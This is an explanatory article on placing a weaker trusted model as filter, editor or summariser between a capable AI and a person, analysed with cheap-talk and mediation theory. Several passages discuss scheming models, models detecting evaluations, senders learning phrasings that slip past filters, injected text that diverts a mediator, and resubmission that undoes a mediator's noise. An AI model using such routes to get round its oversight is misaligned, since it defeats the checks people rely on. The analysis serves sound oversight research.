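# Trusted weaker models as mediators between capable AI systems and people

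## What does it mean to put a weaker trusted model between a capable AI and a person?

Putting a weaker trusted model between a capable AI system and a person means that the person reads the capable system's advice only after it has passed through the weaker model, which may withhold, reword or shorten it. This arrangement is of interest when the capable system knows more than the person about the subject and may have somewhat different aims, because the person then cannot take its advice at face value or easily check it. Game theorists have long studied human go-betweens of this kind, which they call mediators, and their results are relevant to what a model in that position could add and what it would lose.

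A version of this arrangement is already in commercial use. Anthropic's Claude models work through a hard request in text before answering. Developers who build on Claude never receive that text in readable form, but they can get a summary. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning does not receive it. Developers also receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that their software can pass it back to Claude at the next turn of the conversation. On the newest models, developers get the summary only if they ask for it.

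The current documentation describes the summariser only as a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report released with that model in September 2025, calls it "an additional, smaller model". At that time, the summariser was used only when the reasoning ran past a certain length. Most reasoning appeared in full, and developers who needed all of it could apply to the sales team. Today no setting returns the raw text.

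The summariser handles Claude's reasoning but not its final answer, which arrives as a separate block of text. Claude does not write its reasoning for the reader, so a newer feature is a closer match for a model placed between a capable AI and a person. On several recent models, Claude can write short notes between the steps of a long task, telling the person watching what it has just found and what it will do next. These notes also arrive as summaries, so a go-between is rewriting messages that Claude meant for a person.

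### Filtering, editing and summarising

Suppose a city's water department asks a capable model how much of next year's repair budget to spend on one ageing pipeline, and the model returns a sixty-page report.

A filter either passes text on unchanged or blocks it. If one page of the report urges the engineer to sign with a particular supplier before the end of the day, a filter might drop that page and pass on the other fifty-nine. Similarly, when Anthropic redacts part of Claude's reasoning on safety grounds, its interface gives the developer an unreadable encrypted block.

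An editor changes the wording. For example, it might replace "The pipeline is close to catastrophic failure" with "inspectors found corrosion at 12 of 80 joints", if the report contains that figure.

A summariser turns the sixty pages into five lines that give the recommended share of the budget, the main evidence for it and perhaps the main doubt about it.

In practice these operations overlap, since a summary leaves things out as a filter does and rewords things as an editor does. But they fail in different ways. A filter can withhold a page the engineer needs or deliver one that isn't needed, though a marker in place of a missing page would at least alert the engineer. An editor can introduce a falsehood that the capable model never wrote. A summariser can make both kinds of mistake, and its reader will have trouble noticing them without reading the sixty pages the summary was meant to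 replace.

### Two proposals

The best-known proposal for a trustworthy go-between is the Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). It would explain observations and assign probabilities to statements but pursue no goals. One of its uses would be as a guardrail, a filter in the terms above, that checks another AI's outputs before they take effect. The guardrail would first generate the plausible readings of a safety rule, since a rule against causing harm can mean several things. It would then estimate the probability that the other AI's proposed action or answer violates at least one of those readings. If the estimate exceeded a preset threshold, the guardrail would block the output, and a simpler system with narrower limits could take over or a human could decide.

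Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because otherwise the guarded system could find ways round it. They argue that it can be trusted because its agency would be limited. They split agency into intelligence, affordances (the range of things a system can do in the world) and goal-directedness, and propose to keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances and remove the goals. As a short-term substitute, they would fine-tune an existing language model to estimate risks, though they concede that it would not be perfectly reliable.

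Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the idea further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, and they hope to achieve this by training the system so that the real-world effects of its answers never feed back into it. A commenter on the LessWrong page for the earlier paper, *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, objected that the line between agents and non-agents is less sharp than this, since a model trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a player if somebody simply labelled its outputs as moves. The objection has some force for go-betweens, because a predicted probability of harm is also an intervention once it stops a message from reaching a person. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system that only answers questions still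 affects the world through the people who act on its answers, and much of their design aims to keep that influence from serving any goal.

The other proposal concerns research that AI systems carry out themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of such work threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too hard for experts to understand, and that approval without comprehension is meaningless. An obvious remedy is to summarise the work. *Oversight of automated research via summarisation* describes an arrangement in which a "non-scheming" agent, meaning one that does not covertly pursue aims of its own, distils a large body of research into a short summary for a human overseer. In the accompanying toy experiment, a strong model studies an invented language and summarises its grammar under a length cap,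 and a weaker model, standing in for the human, has to translate from the summary.

Both proposals require a go-between without hidden aims, and both allow it to be strong. In practice, if operators cannot vouch for any system as capable as the sender, they may prefer a weaker one that they can vouch for.

### Why trust a weaker model, and how far

The terms "trusted" and "untrusted" models come from AI control, a line of research on getting useful work out of a model that may be working against its operators. From here on, a trusted model is one whose operators have reason to believe it is not working against them, and the model's weakness can be part of that reason.

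One reason to trust a weaker model is that scheming takes ability. To mislead its operators undetected, a model has to know something about its own situation, plan over many steps and stay consistent in what it says. A model that fails at simple versions of these tasks probably can't combine them into a scheme. But this inference depends on how well the tests measure those abilities, and a mediator may need very little of them to mislead someone. It could leave one awkward sentence out of a summary without any long plan. A model that can't scheme can also still make mistakes or be manipulated by the AI whose messages it passes on.

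Another reason to trust weaker models is that they are often older, so bad behaviour has had more chances to surface. The difficulty is goal misgeneralisation, which Bengio and colleagues discuss, where an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and safety testing but different behaviour in deployment. A summariser may have behaved well for years on news articles and meeting notes, but that record doesn't cover text from a much stronger system with something to gain from a slanted summary.

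Weaker models are also easier to test, because people can more often check their work against known answers. But Bengio and colleagues (2026) point to growing evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. A weaker model may well be worse at detecting evaluations, but someone has to test the particular model to find out, and it might detect that test too.

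These considerations make it more likely that a model is safe to rely on, but they don't prove it. They are also not independent, since an operator who has underestimated the model's abilities has reason to doubt all of them at once. Using a weaker model also has a drawback, because a filter that cannot follow an argument cannot tell which step in it is misleading. This is why Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that matches the system it guards.

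### A sender, a receiver and one number

How much a go-between helps depends on how far apart the two parties' aims are and on what they could tell each other without one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of this problem, which economists usually call the Crawford–Sobel model. Its simplest version needs only one unknown number.

Let θ (the state) be the share of the repair budget that would be best for the city to spend on the pipeline. It lies between 0 and 1, and before hearing anything the engineer considers every value equally likely; in other words, θ is uniform on that range. The capable model is the sender and knows θ. The engineer is the receiver, does not know θ, and chooses the share y that the city will actually spend. Their losses are

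receiver's loss = (y − θ)²

sender's loss = (y − (θ + b))²

The number b is the sender's bias, which is greater than zero here. If b is 0.1 and the right share is 0.4, the engineer's loss is lowest when the engineer spends 0.4, and the capable model's loss is lowest when the engineer spends 0.5. Squaring makes large misses much worse than small ones. Below, "loss" on its own means the receiver's expected loss.

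The engineer's average loss can be compared with two benchmarks. An engineer who knew θ would set y equal to it and have zero loss, while one who heard nothing would do best to choose 0.5, with an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

In the model, the sender's messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them does not in itself reduce the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and the receiver cannot verify them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this assumption with the other main approach in economics, in which information is verifiable, so an informed party can withhold it but cannot lie about it. Much of what a language model tells a person is cheap talk or close to it, but a computer-checked proof is not, nor is a program that the person can run against a good set of tests.

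Cheap talk cannot be fully honest when b is above zero. If the engineer took every number at face value, the capable model would report 0.5 when it knew that 0.4 was right. The engineer can foresee this, and so cannot infer the exact value of θ from the report. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour given what the other does, the sender divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval θ lies in.

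With b at 0.1 the arithmetic is short. Say the sender has two messages, "low" for θ below some cut-off a and "high" for θ above it. On hearing "low" the engineer chooses the middle of the lower interval, a/2, and on hearing "high" the middle of the upper one, (1 + a)/2. A sender whose θ sits exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the messages, so its favourite action, a + b, has to lie halfway between those two choices. That gives

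a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, and therefore a = 1/2 − 2b

For b = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.3, and the engineer spends 0.15 or 0.65. The average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 for an engineer who hears nothing. Three intervals are not possible at this bias, so a single message cannot do better. The cut-off formula also shows that the lower interval shrinks to nothing once b reaches 1/4, and a single direct message then conveys no information.

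There is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Economists normally compare arrangements by their best equilibrium, because both parties prefer it before the sender learns θ. Whether real people or models reach that equilibrium is an empirical question.

The sender loses too. Whenever the receiver responds sensibly to what it hears, the sender's average loss equals the receiver's plus b², because the sender bears the same uncertainty as well as the constant gap between their aims. In the example, the sender's loss is 0.041. If it could commit to reporting θ exactly, it would lose only b², or 0.01. Both parties would be better off with more honesty, but once the sender knows θ, it always prefers to overstate it, which leaves room for a third party to help.

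The model uses one number where real advice has many dimensions, and it assumes that everybody knows the bias b. Nobody can simply look up a language model's bias, and it may well change from topic to topic. The model is still useful because it isolates a conflict of aims from every other reason that advice goes wrong.

### The mediator, in theory and as a language model

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) defines a mediator as a neutral and trustworthy third party. The sender privately reports a value of θ to the mediator, who applies a rule that assigns each report a recommendation, either fixed or drawn by lottery. The mediator announces the recommendation, and the receiver is free to follow it or not. Mediation therefore differs from arbitration, where the third party's decision is binding, and from what the paper calls negotiation, where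 the two sides talk face to face for as many rounds as they wish.

A rule works only if the sender does best by telling the mediator the truth and the receiver does best by following the mediator's recommendation. The revelation principle shows that it is enough to consider rules of this kind, because they can achieve any outcome that a more elaborate exchange of messages through a mediator could achieve in equilibrium.

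Commitment means that the mediator is bound to its announced rule, even when another response would look better in a particular case. A garbling is any processing of a message that uses only the message and random chance. Rounding the reported share to the nearest tenth is a garbling, and so is tossing a coin and deleting the number if it lands heads. Looking up the pipeline's inspection records is not, because it brings in outside information. A garbling cannot make a given message more informative about θ, but it can change which message the sender chooses to write. Any gain from a mediator who knows only the sender's report must come from that change.

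The theory thus assumes a mediator that is neutral, committed, uninformed and privately told. Language models fit these assumptions unevenly.

The mediator's neutrality is doubtful. A summariser from the same developer as the sender may share much of its training, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that shared weights, data and training processes may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones. If training biased the sender, the mediator may have picked up some of the same bias. The operator also has its own aims. Anthropic says one purpose of its summaries is to prevent misuse, which is reasonable but differs from telling the reader as much as possible. The disinterested predictor of Bengio and colleagues is in effect an attempt to build in neutrality from the start.

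A model mediator meets the commitment condition only in part. While the operator keeps its weights and instructions frozen, its response to any given text is fixed, apart from the randomness of sampling, which is more than a human mediator can offer. But the operator can unfreeze them. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, documentation from October 2025, noted that summarisation behaviour was subject to change, and AWS's *Extended thinking*, the counterpart from Amazon's cloud business, has the same caution about the summariser's prompt. The theory also requires the sender and the receiver to know the rule, but a developer who reads one of these summaries knows little more about it than Anthropic's assurance that the summary preserves the key ideas. And because a language model receives both its instructions and its material as text, a message can contain words that cause the mediator to depart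 from its rule.

A weaker model knows less than the sender about the matter to be decided, but it has general knowledge and can notice an arithmetic error. A summariser that corrects the error is no longer strictly garbling the message, so it departs from the theory. That could well help the receiver, as long as the correction is right.

Privacy depends on how the operator sets up the system. The summariser of Claude's reasoning meets this condition fairly well, since the developer cannot read the original and the reasoning model never receives the summary. Goltsman and colleagues let the sender hear the recommendation, which does no harm when there is only one decision. Over many decisions, a sender that could compare its messages with the mediator's output could learn which phrasings the mediator passes on. Claude's final answer, however, reaches the person by a separate route. A sender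 that can also communicate directly with the receiver can add to what the mediator left vague, and the theory no longer describes the situation when the receiver listens to both.

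## Does it help if the mediator only removes or shortens what the AI says?

In the basic theory, a mediator that only removes or shortens what the capable model writes does not help compared with having no mediator. The capable model could have conveyed directly anything that such a mediator gives the receiver. The proof is short, but it needs several assumptions, and some of them are doubtful for language models.

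### What direct talk achieves

In a version of the water department example with a larger bias of 0.2, the capable model's target for the city's spending is always 0.2 above the right share.

The capable model can credibly report only intervals, for two reasons. The higher θ is, the more it wants the city to spend, so if it prefers sending "high" to sending "low" at one value of θ, it also prefers "high" at every greater value. The values of θ that lead to any one message therefore form an unbroken interval. And most of these intervals have to be long. Say that one interval has length l, the next one up has length l′, and they meet at a cut point t, so that the engineer's two actions are t − l/2 and t + l′/2. As before, a sender at the cut must be indifferent, which puts its favourite action, t + b, halfway between them:

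t + b = t + (l′ − l)/4, and therefore l′ = l + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.8 here. Two intervals, with lengths 0.1 and 0.9, fill the range exactly. Three intervals would need a total length of more than 2.4, so two is the maximum.

The single cut is at 0.1, and the engineer spends 0.05 on hearing "low" and 0.55 on hearing "high". At the cut, the sender would like 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both. An interval of length l contributes l³/12 to the average loss, so

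loss = (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12 = 0.0608

That is about 27% below the loss of 0.0833 for an engineer who hears nothing.

The engineer can believe "low" because the only alternative overshoots. If θ is 0.05, the capable model's target is 0.25, and the 0.05 the engineer spends after "low" is closer to that than the 0.55 spent after the other message. If a third message led the engineer to spend 0.25, the model would send that one instead, and "low" would lose its meaning. Keeping "low" credible this way causes heavy overspending just above the cut, where the engineer spends 0.55 even when the right share is 0.12.

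Crawford and Sobel showed that the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two parties' preferences become more similar, which fits the lower loss of 0.031 at a bias of 0.1. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the original proof that such interval equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a result by Chen that gives some theoretical support for using the most informative equilibrium as the benchmark. Chen added a few always-honest senders and a few naive receivers to the model. Under a further technical condition, only one equilibrium remains, and it approaches the most informative one as these senders and receivers become rarer.

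### Why a relay or a censor adds nothing

Goltsman and colleagues observe that a mediator who is a "mere relay or censor" has no value in this setting, because the sender could relay or censor the message itself. The same argument applies to any rule without randomness, such as a filter that blocks certain pages, an editor that rewords them, or a summariser that always turns the same report into the same five lines.

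1. Take any equilibrium with the mediator in place. At each value of θ the sender writes a report, the mediator turns it into an output, and the engineer acts on the output.
2. Remove the mediator and let the sender write that output itself. The engineer reads the same words at the same values of θ as before, draws the same conclusions and spends the same share.
3. The sender has no reason to switch to a different one of these outputs. It could already have obtained any of them by writing the report that leads to it, and it preferred not to.
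4. Without the mediator, the sender can also write things that the mediator would never have passed on. The engineer does not expect to see them and can treat each as if it were one of the usual outputs, so they give the sender no new way to move the decision.

Direct talk can therefore produce any outcome that such a mediator can produce. At a bias of 0.2, no such filter, editor or summariser can bring the engineer's loss below 0.0608.

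Suppose the operator knows that the capable model favors a share 0.2 too high, and has the editor subtract 0.2 from every figure. If the right share is 0.4 and the model writes 0.6, the engineer reads 0.4. But a model that accounts for the editor will write 0.8, which the editor reduces to 0.6. The engineer therefore can't trust the corrected figure either, and at best the model's reports can again distinguish only "low" from "high".

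The best outcome remains possible as long as this kind of mediator lets through two outputs that the engineer can tell apart, because the sender can use one to mean "low" and the other to mean "high". If the mediator reduces every report to the same paragraph, it destroys that information and the loss rises to 0.0833. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) mention a sender who wants the same action whatever the facts are, as a sales assistant might always want a sale. A filter can't help in that case, because such a sender conveys nothing even when it communicates directly.

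The proof doesn't apply to a rule that includes a lottery, because if the sender ran the lottery itself, it would pick the result it preferred. The next section discusses such rules.

For rules that don't use randomness, the result assumes that the sender adapts to the filter, that only the sender, not the mediator or the person, has private information, that the person could have read the original message, and that a message affects only what the person believes.

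### Does the capable model adapt to the filter?

The evidence so far suggests that a model that is only told about a conflict of interest does not behave like the sender in the theory. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the sender's role. Each model saw the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote one short message. Instead of a human receiver, the researchers used a statistical decoder, fitted to the messages afterwards, to estimate the state from each message.

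The models revealed far more information than the theory allows. At a bias of 0.12, the largest in the experiment, the best equilibrium has two intervals and scores 0.18 on a scale where 0 is no information and 1 is full revelation. The models averaged 0.82, excluding one that often broke the required format. Most of the time they stated the true value plus their bias, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made little difference.

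A sender like this presumably wouldn't adapt to a filter either, but that doesn't by itself make the filter useful. The message already contains nearly all the model's information about θ, and an engineer who knows the bias can subtract it without help. The filter may do more damage than in the theory, because the sender no longer rewords its message to get around it. If the capable model always writes θ + 0.2 and the filter reports only whether the figure is above 0.7, the engineer learns which half of the range θ is in and has a loss of 0.021. That is lower than the equilibrium loss of 0.0608, but the engineer could have had a loss of zero by reading the original message and subtracting 0.2.

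It is less clear that models will keep behaving this way. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. So some models can produce the strategic answer, or at least recall it. Using that answer would not have helped them in this experiment, since the decoder learned how each model used its words and vagueness only made the resulting action less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show what the same models would do where vagueness helps them.

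Training on reward could create the incentive that a prompt does not. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied a simple learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each message in each state. The receiver always knows the algorithm's current strategy and responds optimally. They proved that, once the bias exceeds a small threshold, the algorithm never settles on any of the Crawford–Sobel equilibria. In simulations at biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it used one or more fixed messages for the highest states. Its messages for lower states kept changing, as it began using for each state a message it had previously used for a higher one. Because the receiver tracked these changes, both parties did better than in the best equilibrium.

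In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) let both the sender and the receiver learn, and found that play did converge to equilibrium. At intermediate biases, the sender conveyed as much information as in the best or second-best equilibrium. The receiver may explain the difference. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who adapts more slowly than the sender would end up with less information, and people reading a model's advice may well be slow to adapt.

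How well a filter works in practice depends on whether the capable model is trained with it in place. If the model's reward depends on what people decide after reading the filtered text, training will tend to favour phrasings that survive the filter. A model whose reward has never depended on what gets through has little incentive to write around it. Operators have some control over this, and should be wary of training the capable model against a filter if they want it to keep working as it did in testing.

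### Does the mediator know anything itself?

In the second step of the proof, the sender writes the mediator's output itself. It can't do that reliably if the output also depends on facts the mediator has found elsewhere.

*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models an AI assistant that stands between two workers whose aims differ from each other's and from the firm's. If the assistant forwards the workers' reports unchanged, the outcome is the same as if they had communicated directly with the same public information. Any benefit comes from the information the assistant has about the project and how it discloses it. In an extension, the assistant has access to both the state of the project and a worker's report before it decides what to deliver. Selective forwarding then serves the firm at least as well as passing everything on, and in some cases better.

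Sharing that knowledge can also backfire. When the project forecast is high enough, a worker with moderate preferences gains by claiming stronger ones, so announcing the forecast before the workers report can make their reports less truthful. A mediator that shared its knowledge with the capable model could similarly make that model's reports less truthful.

The no-information assumption usually doesn't fully hold for a weaker language model. The model can at least catch arithmetic errors, and an operator can also give it the pipeline's inspection records. How much this helps depends on what the mediator can check, which a later section covers.

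### More than one informed party

Goltsman and colleagues note an exception to their result. When both sides have private information, a censor may need to see both reports to decide what to withhold, which neither side could do alone. For example, a buyer and a seller may each be unwilling to tell the other the worst price they would accept, but they could tell a go-between who announces only whether their acceptable prices overlap.

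Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, analyse a harder case, in which two countries dispute a prize and each privately knows whether it is strong or weak. The mediator talks to each in confidence and sometimes proposes an equal split even when one is strong and the other weak. The strong side cannot tell that its opponent is weak, so it accepts terms it would otherwise refuse. Admitting weakness to the mediator is therefore less dangerous than admitting it to the opponent. When war is very costly or the uncertainty is large, this arrangement leads to war less often than one or two rounds of direct talk. However, the mediator also randomises its proposals, so the reduction is not due to withholding information alone.

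*Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of systems built from multiple language models, describes a design in which several agents write at the same time and a summariser merges their messages, and warns that the summariser may misrepresent them. If the agents are ten copies of one model that have read the same files, though, they have much the same information and probably the same bias, so the theory for a single sender is still a fair approximation. Confidential mediation is more useful when agents act for different clients, or when the person has information that the capable model should not see. For example, if the engineer knows that the city plans to abandon a district in five years, the mediator could use this to choose what to pass on, without revealing the plan to the capable model.

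### A report too long to read

The theory assumes that reading takes the engineer no time or effort. That is plainly false for a sixty-page report, and the problem is worse for large-scale research run by AI. This might suggest that the mediator is useful mainly because it shortens what the engineer has to read.

The proof still largely holds when the reader is short of time. An engineer with time for five lines can ask the capable model for five lines. The capable model could write anything the summariser would, and it has more knowledge of the subject, so lack of time is a good reason to want a short message but not to have a second model write it.

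One possible reason is that the long text, like Claude's reasoning, was not written for the reader. If Claude summarised that reasoning itself, it would be writing a new message for whoever was going to read it. If the capable model is biased, its reasoning may be less slanted than its own summary would be, and a separate summariser could avoid some of the added slant. This depends on the model continuing to reason without strategically shaping what it writes, which again depends partly on what the operator trains on. A long report may also contain evidence that a mediator with enough time could check, though checking goes beyond shortening.

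### Messages that do more than inform

In the last step of the proof, the engineer can neutralise an unexpected message by treating it like a familiar one. This fails if the message does damage regardless of what the engineer believes about θ. For example, a script in the report might delete files when the engineer runs it, or an appendix might expose residents' personal data. The misuse that Anthropic wants its summaries to prevent is also this kind of harm.

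The step also fails if the reader can't discount what the sender writes. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites earlier work on credulity, in which receivers trust messages too much even though they know the sender's incentives. An engineer who follows a model that writes θ + 0.2 will overspend by 0.2 every time, for a loss of 0.04. In this case, the editor that subtracts 0.2 removes the whole loss, provided the model doesn't respond by inflating its figures further.

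Of the five assumptions, this one fails most clearly for language models, and here a plain filter can help by blocking some messages entirely. Its value depends on its mistakes. Suppose that one report in a hundred is harmful, and that the filter blocks nine in ten of those but also one harmless report in twenty. Each harmless report it blocks leaves the engineer to decide without advice, which adds 0.0225 to the loss at a bias of 0.2. The filter then reduces the overall loss if a harmful report would have added more than about 0.12 to the engineer's loss on balance, or about one and a half times the loss from having no advice at all. A script that deletes the city's records would easily exceed that threshold, but a page of pushy sales language may not. A capable model that adapts to the filter could also put the same pressure into words that pass.

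## How can a mediator that adds noise deliver more information?

A mediator that sometimes replaces the sender's message at random can leave the person better informed than direct talk would. The noise destroys part of what the sender writes, but a sender that expects it has less reason to be vague. With the right amount of noise, the added precision outweighs the information destroyed. In the water department example with a bias of 0.2, the best rule of this kind lowers the engineer's loss from 0.0608 to 0.0533.

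### What noise does to a fixed message

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what a go-between can do with a given message. If the mediator's output Y depends on the state θ only through the sender's message M, then

I(θ; Y) ≤ I(θ; M)

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Engineers use the inequality to bound what a receiver can learn through an imperfect channel. *Strategic Gaussian Signaling under Linear Sensitivity Mismatch* (2026) does this for a sender and receiver with different aims.

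The same limit applies to the engineer's loss. An engineer who had the original message could run the mediator's lottery on it and act on the result, so having the original can't be worse than having the noisy version.

All of this takes the sender's behaviour as given. Whitmeyer (2020) points out in *Bayesian Elicitation* that a receiver would never want a blurred view of a message from nature, but a sender chooses its message knowing how much of it the receiver will see.

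### Why the sender reveals more

With direct talk at a bias of 0.2, the engineer spends 0.05 after hearing "low" and 0.55 after hearing "high", and the sender says "low" only when θ is below 0.1. If θ is 0.15, the sender wants the city to spend 0.35, which is closer to 0.55 than to 0.05, so it says "high". It would say "low" if the engineer spent somewhat more after hearing it.

If the mediator occasionally changes "high" to "low", an engineer who hears "low" spends more, because θ might really be high. The sender is then willing to say "low" in more states, so the two messages divide the range of states more evenly. Blume and colleagues found this effect in the Crawford–Sobel model and showed that a small enough amount of noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2. Between 1/4 and 1/2, where a direct message conveys nothing, any amount of noise helps.

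*Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) retells an older example from the economist Roger Myerson. A sender can choose whether to send a messenger pigeon, and half the pigeons get lost. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. A sender that would rather not be identified can therefore stay silent without giving itself away, while one that wants to be identified sends the pigeon and succeeds half the time. If every pigeon arrived, silence would reveal as much as a message, and the arrangement would no longer work.

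A sender that ran the lottery itself would pick the result it preferred, as a small example in the same article shows. There are two equally likely states, and both parties do better than with no communication if the receiver ends up two-thirds sure of the true one. The sender can't achieve this by sending the accurate message two times in three, because once it knows the state, it strictly prefers the receiver's response to the accurate message and would send that message every time. The receiver would then be certain of the state and would respond in the way the sender likes least. A mediator can keep the receiver two-thirds sure by passing the message on with probability 1/3 and otherwise picking one of the two messages by coin toss.

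Language models have the same difficulty. Hasani Balyani and colleagues observe that a model giving advice usually writes after it has seen the relevant facts and cannot commit to a signalling policy that others could verify.

### The best possible rule

Goltsman and colleagues proved that, when b is below 1/2, no mediation rule can bring the receiver's loss below

b(1 − b)/3

and that some rule always achieves this. The two conditions that every rule has to meet become exact constraints here:

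- Truthful reporting: at every θ, the sender's expected loss is lowest when it reports θ itself.
- Willing obedience: each recommendation equals the average value of θ in the cases where the mediator makes that recommendation.

Obedience ties the receiver's loss to how much the recommendations vary. Call that loss L and the variance of the recommendations V. The variance of θ is 1/12, and since each recommendation is the average of the states behind it, this total splits exactly into the part the recommendations reveal and the part that remains:

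L = 1/12 − V

Truthfulness determines how the sender's loss changes with θ. A sender that already does best by telling the truth gains nothing, to a first approximation, from a slightly different report. So as θ rises, its expected loss changes only because its own target moves, at a rate of 2(θ + b − ȳ), where ȳ is the average recommendation at that θ. Adding up these changes from θ = 0 and averaging over all states gives

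sender's average loss = L₀ + 2V + b − 1/6

where L₀ is the sender's expected loss when θ is 0. The sender's average loss is also L + b², because obedience makes the receiver respond sensibly. Combining the three equations gives

L = b(1 − b)/3 + L₀/3

Rules that satisfy both constraints can differ only in L₀, the sender's loss at the lowest state. This loss is a squared distance, so it can't be negative, and the best rule makes it zero by always recommending b, the sender's preferred action, when θ is 0.

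The same formula applies to direct talk, since a mediator could reproduce its outcome. At a bias of 0.2, a sender with θ = 0 wants 0.2 and gets 0.05, so L₀ is 0.0225. One third of that is 0.0075, which is the whole difference between 0.0608 and 0.0533. An engineer who hears nothing spends 0.5, so L₀ is 0.09 and the loss is 0.0833, as before.

### The rule at a bias of 0.2

At this bias, Goltsman and colleagues' formula gives an optimal rule that works as follows. The sender privately reports θ to the mediator. With probability 1/16, the mediator ignores the report and recommends 0.2. Otherwise it recommends 0.2 if the report is below 0.2 and 0.6 if it is above.

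The engineer is willing to follow both recommendations. A recommendation of 0.6 means that θ is between 0.2 and 1, and the average of that range is 0.6. A recommendation of 0.2 can arise in two ways. Either θ is below 0.2, which has probability 0.2 and an average state of 0.1, or θ is above 0.2 and the noise has struck, which has probability 0.8/16 = 0.05 and an average state of 0.6. The average over both is

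(0.2 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6) / 0.25 = 0.2

The sender is willing to tell the truth. Its report makes no difference when the noise occurs, so it only has to compare 0.2 with 0.6. When θ is 0.2, the sender's target is 0.4, halfway between the two. It prefers 0.2 when θ is lower and 0.6 when θ is higher.

The engineer's loss has three parts:

| Case | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|
| θ below 0.2, engineer spends 0.2 | 0.2³/3 ≈ 0.0027 |
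| θ above 0.2, engineer spends 0.6 | (15/16) × 0.8³/12 = 0.0400 |
| θ above 0.2, noise strikes, engineer spends 0.2 | (1/16) × 0.8³/3 ≈ 0.0107 |

The exact total is 0.16/3, or 0.0533, about 12% less than with direct talk. The sender's loss falls by the same absolute amount, from 0.1008 to 0.0933.

These figures are consistent with the data-processing inequality. Knowing whether θ is above or below 0.2 gives 0.72 bits of information about θ. The mediator passes on 0.54 bits, so it loses information, but direct talk, with its cut at 0.1, delivers only 0.47 bits. All these figures are calculated from the model, not measured in a real system.

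Blume and colleagues divide the effect of noise into three parts, and the same division helps here. If the sender used the new cut at 0.2 and every message arrived intact, the engineer's loss would fall from 0.0608 to 0.0433. Losing one message in sixteen raises the loss to 0.0458 if the engineer knows which messages are genuine, and to 0.0533 if the engineer doesn't. Most of the loss added by the noise therefore comes from the engineer's uncertainty about whether a message is genuine. That part is unavoidable, because without the uncertainty the engineer would spend 0.1 on a low recommendation instead of 0.2.

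An operator may reasonably dislike a mediator that recommends 0.2 after a report that calls for far more. If the pipeline then bursts, knowing that the rule was optimal on average will be little comfort. The mediator could avoid stating anything false by withholding some messages instead, since Blume and colleagues note that losing messages works as well as garbling them. It could recommend 0.6 for fifteen high reports in sixteen and stay silent in every other case, and an engineer who knew the rule would take silence to mean 0.2. The engineer would make the same decisions as before, including the occasional large mistakes.

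### What people do in the laboratory

Paid volunteers respond to noise roughly as the theory predicts, but they gain little of the benefit. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in an experiment also titled *Mediated Talk*, used two equally likely states, s and t. The receiver could choose the best action for s, the best action for t, or a safe compromise. With direct talk, a sender in state t would earn 10 points by revealing the state and 80 by convincing the receiver that it was s, so honest communication could not last. In the mediated version, the computer passed on every "t" message but replaced half of the "s" messages with "t".

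Over the rounds, senders most commonly came to send the same message in both states under direct talk, but different messages under mediation. Mediation's advantage in earnings was moderate. A substantial share of senders kept hiding the state under mediation, and receivers read too much into messages under both arrangements. On average, receivers earned less than they would have by ignoring every message and choosing the compromise.

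The second finding matters more for a working engineer. The rule is optimal only if the engineer gives a recommendation of 0.2 exactly the right amount of doubt. An engineer who takes it as firm evidence of a healthy pipeline would spend 0.1 and lose much of the benefit of the noise.

### How resending and bypass undo the gain

A sender in a high state wants the recommendation of 0.6, so it will resubmit its report after a failure if it can. Repeated attempts would nearly eliminate the noise, since ten pigeons carrying the same report would all get lost only about once in a thousand times.

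Suppose the mediator draws a fresh lottery for each submission, the sender may submit twice, and the engineer spends the higher amount if either submission produces the high recommendation. The chance that noise blocks a high report falls from 1/16 to 1/256. An engineer who hears only the low recommendation now has good reason to think that θ is low, and spends less. Senders just below the old cut then switch to reporting high. In the new equilibrium, the cut falls from 0.2 to about 0.115 and the engineer's loss rises to 0.0588, so one extra attempt removes nearly three quarters of the gain. With unlimited attempts, the outcome is the same as with direct talk.

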